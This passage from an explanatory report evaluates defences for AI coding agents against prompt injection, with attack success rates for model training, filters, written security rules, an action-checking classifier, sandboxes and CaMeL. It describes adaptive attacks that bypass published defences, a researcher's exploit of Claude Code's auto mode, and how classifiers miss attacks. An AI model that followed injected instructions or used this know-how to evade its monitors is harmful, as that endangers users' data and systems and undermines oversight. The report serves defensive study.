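The alerts could still help to expose an attack. Under the same assumptions, the poisoned model would raise the total from about 326 to 520 alerts per 1,000 suggestions. A team that records alerts by model and type of flaw would have a good chance of noticing such an increase after switching models, if the scanner can detect the flaw.

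### Sending alerts back to the model

A tool can pass each alert to the model instead of to a programmer. Lunghi and colleagues interrupted models as soon as Semgrep raised an alert and had them rewrite the code with the warning in their instructions. On RiskyPy, this raised the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own work without an analyser achieved 63.5% but used far more tokens. Two older Qwen models did not improve significantly with either method.

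False alarms can do more damage when models receive them than when people do, because people tend to ignore them. BaxBench requires each server to accept connections from outside its container, and Semgrep flags that setting as a risk. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions gave the task priority over the warning. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of applications that worked and resisted attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out alerts that conflict with the task before the model sees them.

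### When the scanner also keeps the score

A defence can look much better than it is when a study uses the same analyser to block flaws and to count them. The counts before and after the defence both omit any flaw the analyser fails to detect.

Among the 1,080 GPT-4o samples, 390 of every 1,000 were vulnerable, and Semgrep's recall was 54%. False alarms aside, Semgrep would detect 211 vulnerable samples per 1,000 before screening and none afterwards, an apparent reduction of 100%. The actual number would fall from 390 to 179, a reduction of 54%.

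Lunghi and colleagues measured this effect directly. They tested four ways of guiding a model with an analyser, on three models each. The share of working programs with no analyser alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, by 12 to 48 percentage points. According to the independent judge, the improvement was significant in only two. With Qwen2.5-72B, interrupting the model at each alert raised the share of working programs with no alerts by 25.1 points, but the share of working programs judged secure by the independent judge fell by 4.1 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

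The CodeShield test avoided this problem because Tran and colleagues used CodeQL to decide which code was vulnerable. If they had also used CodeQL as the defence, it would have blocked every successful attack by definition. Using a different tool to evaluate the code only partly solves the problem, because both tools may miss the same vulnerabilities, as CodeQL and Semgrep largely did. A more reliable check is to attack the finished programs or have people label a sample that includes code the scanner passed. Of nine papers on secure code generation from 2025 that Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed, eight used static analysers to evaluate the code, and four of those included no manual inspection.

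## Protecting a coding agent from injected instructions

An agent can run a hostile command or leak a password before anyone reviews its code. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, filter or mark that material before the model sees it, and limit what the agent can do. The first two defences make a harmful action less likely, while limits reduce the damage if the agent attempts one anyway.

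### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

A developer can train a model to resist injected instructions by giving it tasks in which a tool result contains an instruction from a third party, and rewarding it for finishing the user's task without following that instruction. The developer then looks for attacks that still work and adds them to the training. Nobody can list every possible hostile text, so the model has to generalise from these examples. Ye and colleagues found that models judge the source of a text largely by how it sounds, which is a reason to expect gaps in that generalisation.

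The most detailed recent comparison is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to attack the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each and kept them hidden from Anthropic. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as stolen data, financial fraud or a phished password.

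Each product ran once with every action allowed and once with its automatic check, in which a model reviews the agent's actions.

| Models | Every action allowed | With the automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

If the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts. The check could then have prevented at most two attacks, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models. The check helped GPT-5.6 Sol much more, cutting successful attacks from 137 to 42 in 720 attempts.

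Anthropic sells one of the products and paid for the test, though it discloses several conditions that affect the comparison. Both agents used Trajectory Labs' browser tools, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic check the week before Anthropic published. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adjust them to the models in the table.

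Anthropic also tests its models against attackers who adapt. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that read the June 2026 system card (the safety report published with a new model), adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario.

The meaning of 0.41% depends on what it counts. If it is the share of single attempts that worked, the chance of at least one success in 200 tries at a scenario could be as high as

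1 − (1 − 0.0041)²⁰⁰ ≈ 56%

compared with 98.5% for Opus 4.8. The chance would be lower if the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios. But if 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, Fable 5 is far more secure than that. A buyer should find out which rate a vendor is reporting before comparing two models.

Anthropic also reports in the same card that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate yet on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a commentary on the next system card, notes a further improvement in resistance to indirect prompt injection. These rates don't cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced the tested models as the two companies' top models in November.

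Training a model to resist injected instructions adds no extra step while the agent works, but it can reduce the amount of useful work the agent does. In the replay of real GitHub attacks, Claude Opus 5.5 obeyed none of them but gave no answer to about half of the items. A company that rents a model also has to rely on the vendor for this training.

### Filtering and marking what the agent reads

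A filter examines a web page, file or tool result before the model uses it. If it finds something suspicious, the software can remove the text, stop the agent or add a warning. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic runs probes on material from outside sources. Probes are usually small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. When one detects a likely injection, the software adds a warning to the context before the model receives the result.

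When the probe flags a harmless page, a warning does less harm than removing the text, because the agent can still use the page. But the model that the attacker is trying to mislead still decides whether to follow the text. Removing the text avoids this, but could also remove something the task needs. Among the detectors tested on rule files, for example, those that caught most of the poisoned files also flagged at least 11% of ordinary ones. Narrower filters can be safer, such as one that deletes hidden comments only when an outsider wrote them.

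Marking keeps all the text and labels the untrusted parts. One such method, Spotlighting, transforms outside text or puts it between markers, and instructs the model not to obey anything in it. Spotlighting needs no second model and raises no false alarms, but it works only if the model follows this instruction. Role tags, which work in a similar way, had very little effect in the experiments by Ye and colleagues.

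Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSHIELD*, tested Spotlighting against harmful requests to coding agents. With Spotlighting, the agents refused 13.8% of requests to run harmful code, compared with 11.5% without any defence. Prompt Guard 2, a filter from Meta, did not raise refusals. The Spotlighting result is weak evidence about injected text, because the harmful requests came through the user's own channel, which Spotlighting is not meant to mark as untrusted.

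### Written security rules

The same researchers proposed SkillShield, a set of security rules that the operator puts in the agent's system prompt, which holds its standing instructions. A model writes the rules in advance, either from known attacks or from records of an undefended agent's failures. The rules are at most 10,000 characters long, or about 2,400 tokens, and stay in the context for the whole session. The operator needs neither access to the weights of the agent's model nor a second model to check each action.

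Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested SkillShield in August 2026 on RedCode, a benchmark of requests to run harmful commands or write malware. They used half the cases to write the rules and the other half to test them on six models. The table gives the average attack success rate for harmful commands.

| Rules in the prompt | Written from known attacks | Written from recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| One general set for all types of attack | 43.6% | 40.1% |
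| A set for a group of related attacks | 36.2% | 35.4% |
| A set for one exact type of attack | 14.5% | 10.1% |

Without any rules the rate was 67.4%. Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model with 8 billion parameters, brought it down to 42.7%, and the general set of rules did about as well. General rules written from known attacks also cut the average severity of the malware the models wrote from 3.37 to 0.58 on a ten-point scale.

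The 14.5% and 10.1% rates apply only when the operator knows which type of attack to expect. Most operators of coding agents don't, so the first row is the relevant one. Even there, the benefit varied by attack. The general rules written from known attacks cut the success rate from 62.9% to 16.8% for one group of attacks but only from 72.9% to 66.8% for another. The rules also gave some protection against new types of attack. When the researchers left a type out of the material used to write the rules, one model, DeepSeek V3.2, carried out attacks of that type 43.9% of the time, compared with 79.0% with no rules.

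The agents refused only 0.14% of 731 ordinary software tasks on safety grounds, but Wu, Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether the agents could still complete their tasks. With the general rules written from recorded failures, GPT-oss-120B refused just 0.1% of the harmful requests but usually failed when it tried to comply, so only 7.4% of the attacks succeeded. The rules may have made it worse at running commands in general, which is a reason to measure task completion too. Without this model, the average attack success rate for those rules rises from 40.1% to 46.7%.

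SkillShield's results can't be assumed to apply to prompt injection. In RedCode, the agent receives an openly harmful request, and the researchers make no separate claim about instructions hidden in project files. Zhu and colleagues gave an agent working in poisoned repositories security rules, including bans on running unverified code and a requirement to confirm before making network requests. The rules raised the alert rate but did not clearly lower attack success.

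The two results are compatible. A rule against harmful commands helps when the agent can tell that a command is harmful, but in the poisoned repositories the agent often triggered the hostile code just by running the project's tests. Rules are easy to add to any agent, but these experiments give no reason to rely on them against a poisoned project.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Many defences look strong when their developers test them against a fixed list of attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested such defences against adaptive attackers. Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, is the source of the bypass rates in Maloyan and Namiot's review.

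"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's own safety rules). The defences included training methods, protective prompts and filters. In their original evaluations, most had kept attack success rates near zero. The paper tailored its attacks to each defence, using some combination of automated search guided by the model's internal gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human attackers. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

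A near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can resist a determined attacker. The researchers could try many variants and see how close each had come, so their result doesn't mean that 90% of hostile GitHub issues will succeed. Someone who posts an issue on a stranger's project gets fewer tries and less feedback. But an attacker who buys access to the same commercial agent can practise in private and post only the version that works.

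The 12 defences also predate the Claude and GPT models in the July 2026 test, so their bypass rates can't be used as estimates for those models. The work on those defences is more useful as a guide to how a vendor should run a test. Trajectory Labs measured whether attacks tuned on one model would transfer to newer ones. To measure resistance to an adaptive attacker, it would have had to tune the attacks again on each new model, with the automatic check switched on.

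### Human approval and automatic checks

The most familiar limit on a coding agent is a prompt asking the user to approve each command, which works only if the user reads the commands. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

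Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier that checks whether each action is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude can look for a safer method or ask the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study.

Anthropic's counts also show that the testers would have added little to the classifier. They rejected only six dangerous commands that it had allowed, so using both would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, and missed 110. The testers were working on a study project and might have been more careful with their own machines. The study compared only dangerous commands, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

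Real sessions give some support for the same conclusion. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and people who choose auto mode may do different work from those who don't, so the difference may not be entirely due to the classifier.

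Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, which cut its miss rate across the full set from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared, but a carefully written attack still had a real chance of getting past the classifier.

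Auto mode appears to inconvenience users only modestly. Its classifier uses some extra tokens for each action, and about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, included at least one block. Anthropic doesn't report how many of those blocks were mistakes. It acknowledges that auto mode cannot eliminate the risk and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Sandboxes, networks and credentials

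A sandbox makes some actions impossible, even if the agent attempts them and a classifier rates them as acceptable. The operator runs the agent in a container or virtual machine that holds only the project's files, and the operating system blocks access to everything else. An injected instruction then can't make the agent send out a password file that is stored outside the sandbox.

The operator also has to control the agent's network access. An agent that can read a secret and contact any server can leak the secret with one command. Operators usually restrict the agent to a list of approved destinations, but if the list includes a code-hosting site, the agent could still push private code to a public repository. Anthropic added a check for this case, in which the classifier looks up whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted.

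Willison, a programmer who wrote an early post on prompt injection, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent that lacks any one of these can't leak private data through an injection. An operator can apply this test without estimating how often the model obeys hostile text. However, the test covers only leaks, and an injected instruction could still cause an agent without network access to delete files.

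Limits on what an agent can do prevent only the harms they cover. In the tests of automated pull request reviews, removing a stored credential or the agent's general shell access left most of the successful attacks working. A sandboxed agent can also write vulnerable code into the project, and that code leaves the sandbox when someone merges it.

How much a sandbox limits an agent's usefulness depends on the task. An agent without network access can usually edit a function, but it may be unable to install the packages a project needs or look up current documentation. Each exception to the restrictions restores some of the agent's usefulness but also some of the risk. The sandbox may also have gaps. For example, Codex's sandbox for shell commands doesn't cover third-party tools.

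### Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data

A more ambitious design prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions at all. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the work between two models and an ordinary program:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take.
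2. A second model reads the untrusted material, for instance to extract a date or write a summary. It can't call any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the data against a security policy. The policy might forbid sending the contents of a private file to an outside address.

Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to summarise the week's closed issues in a changelog. The program would fetch the issues, have the second model summarise each one, and write the result to a file. If an issue contained a request to upload the project's credentials, the changelog could at worst end up with strange text in it, because the program has no upload step.

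CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style work for agents, with a guarantee against the injections its policies cover. An undefended agent solved 84%. The loss is small, but much of the work in AgentDojo is easier to plan in advance than programming is. An agent fixing a bug has to decide what to do next from the files and error messages it reads, and an attacker may have written any of them. Letting this text influence the plan breaks the separation between the plan and untrusted data, but an agent that can't use the text to plan can't do much debugging.

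The guarantee is also limited to actions and the flow of data. It does not cover whether the data is true, so the second model could still produce a false summary or vulnerable code. CaMeL therefore suits fixed jobs such as sorting, summarising and reporting better than open-ended programming.

### The dispute over Claude Opus 5

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans from 14 August 2026, and cited the zero successes in 720 attempts as support. Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that layered defences could reduce the success rate of unseen injection attacks to about zero. The layers were model training, probes on the input and a classifier that compares actions with the user's intent.

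In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, published on 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi, 2026) asked Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to summarise a website he controlled. His code ran on the machine in 60% to 80% of attempts, but the samples were very small. According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main version of the attack worked in three of five runs, and two configurations of a second version worked in three of five and four of five.

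Together, the attacks succeeded in 10 of 15 runs, or 67% (confidence interval 42% to 85%). Rehberger was reporting attacks he had developed for Opus 5, so the interval describes how reliably those attacks work, not how often a new attack on the model would succeed.

A classifier that blocks destructive commands may also block an attempt to undo damage. In a few runs of the demonstration, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the hostile process, but auto mode blocked the command (Willison, 2026).

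The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was by design. Crosley takes this as a sign that developers have been relying on the wrong layer of their set-up.

Four days after the post, Willison accepted an objection from a commenter called hyperpape that Rehberger's demonstration was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison now describes it as a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's environment leads to the exploit.

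The objection is correct. Trajectory Labs tested injected instructions, while Rehberger tested whether a hostile website could get code to run by any means, and a model that ignored every instruction in its data could still have run his code. His result therefore doesn't contradict the measured rate for prompt injection. But that rate is a limited guide to a user's risk, because the user suffers the same harm whether or not the attack counts as prompt injection.

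The objection also doesn't apply to every demonstration. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a separate attack that did use injected instructions. It ran code through Claude Code in auto mode, including with Sonnet 5, and through Codex with its automatic review. Sonnet 5 was one of the three models with no successful attacks against them in the commissioned test.

An average can easily hide such a case. If Trajectory Labs had added a 73rd scenario that worked two-thirds of the time to its 72 that never worked, the overall rate would have been

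(72 × 0 + 0.67) / 73 ≈ 0.9%

A vendor could truthfully report an average attack success rate below 1% for an agent that one known attack defeats most of the time. The highest rate matters more than the average when an attacker can choose the scenario. The more cautious upper limit of 5%, which comes from counting scenarios instead of attempts, also bounds only the average.

### Whether a low attack rate is enough

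People who trust model training have a stronger case than they did a year ago. The Claude models in the commissioned test resisted all but about 0.09% of the attacks even with every action allowed, and Anthropic has since released newer ones. Real attacks are also rare. An agent that reads 10,000 issues, at the average rate of one attack per 3.3 million items on GitHub, would face

10,000 × (1 / 3,300,000) × 0.0009 ≈ 0.000003

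expected successes, or one for every 370,000 such agents. At the 66.5% success rate from the test with malicious issues, it was one for every 500. The commissioned test used different attacks, so this is only a rough comparison, but a model would have to do very much worse than 0.09% before injection became a likely event for an ordinary user.

Another practical argument against strict limits is that people switch off protections that interrupt them, as a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions show. A well-trained model protects every user without any set-up. It can also judge cases that a fixed rule can't, such as whether deleting a folder is part of the task.

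*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, Rehberger's Embrace The Red, several universities and other organisations, argues against treating a low measured attack success rate as evidence of security. It recommends that developers treat the model as an untrusted component and make the surrounding system enforce the security properties that must always hold. Operating systems treat ordinary programs in much the same way, preventing a program from reading another user's files rather than estimating how likely it is to do so.

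On this view, training can't provide assurance because attackers look for inputs on which the model fails, and there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. Rehberger's demonstration fits this argument, as does the work on adaptive attacks, in which most defences with reported attack success rates near zero failed once someone searched for their weaknesses.

Adding more model-based layers helps less than it may seem to. If a model obeys a share p of attacks and a classifier independently misses a share m of the resulting actions, then

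attack success rate = p × m

If the two layers failed independently, at rates of 0.09% for the model and Apollo's 7% for the classifier, about one attack in 16,000 would get past both. But they may fail on the same attacks. An attack that makes a dangerous action look like an ordinary part of the task can get past both the model and a classifier that checks whether actions are relevant to the task. A container without credentials doesn't fail for that reason, so its protection is closer to independent.

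Limits can fail too, because they block only what someone remembered to forbid and the software that enforces them can contain flaws. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes system-level security as a complement to robust models, and Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes work, so the two sides are closer than the August dispute suggests. They disagree mainly about the default. Anthropic considers auto mode safe enough for most users' everyday work, while Rehberger and Willison would put any unattended agent in a sandbox.

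An individual operator's risk depends on whether anyone has a reason to target their agent in particular and how much harm one successful attack would do. The GitHub average is a fair guide for a programmer unknown to attackers, but not for a popular project. A low success rate is much more acceptable when the worst outcome is a lost afternoon of work than when it is a malicious release sent to thousands of users.

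### Which layer suits which deployment

| Deployment | Layer to rely on first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer's agent, working on the company's own code | A well-trained model with automatic checks on its actions | Some blocked commands |
| An agent that installs or tests unfamiliar projects | A disposable container with no credentials and few network destinations | Set-up time, and some failed installations |
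| An agent that sorts issues or reviews pull requests on a public project | Narrow permissions, such as choosing from a fixed list of labels | The agent can't investigate a problem by running code |
| A long unattended run with web access | A virtual machine, approved network destinations and monitoring | Someone has to maintain the list and read the logs |
| A fixed workflow that processes outside documents | Separation of instructions and data, as in CaMeL | Tasks that don't fit a plan made in advance |
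| An agent that can change production systems or publish software | Human approval of those actions, with the credentials held outside the agent | Delay |

When an agent works on an unfamiliar project, the container it runs in matters more than the choice of model. A poisoned test file can steal a secret when the agent runs it, even if the agent never reads it. The container should hold nothing worth stealing, and the operator should discard it afterwards so that a hidden script can't run again.

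An agent that handles issues for a public project receives text from anyone with an account. It rarely needs a shell or secrets to choose a label, so the operator can remove both with little loss. The operator should also load rule files only from the project's accepted code, because several models that resisted hostile text in a pull request's description followed the same text in a proposed rule file. A stronger model is worth paying for if the budget allows, because GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the replay of real attacks, was the only one that followed any of the injected instructions.

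A company that rents its model can't train it, but it can choose a vendor based on results against adaptive attacks and add written rules at almost no cost. It should check that the rules don't reduce the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes, which the SkillShield tests didn't measure.

Human approval works best when the agent asks for it rarely. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to run a single command, but 39% of the plans Claude presents. This gap suggests that people pay attention to requests that seem important, though they may also have more reasons to dislike a plan. An operator can let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and require approval only for actions that affect something outside it, such as a merge, a release or a change to a live system.
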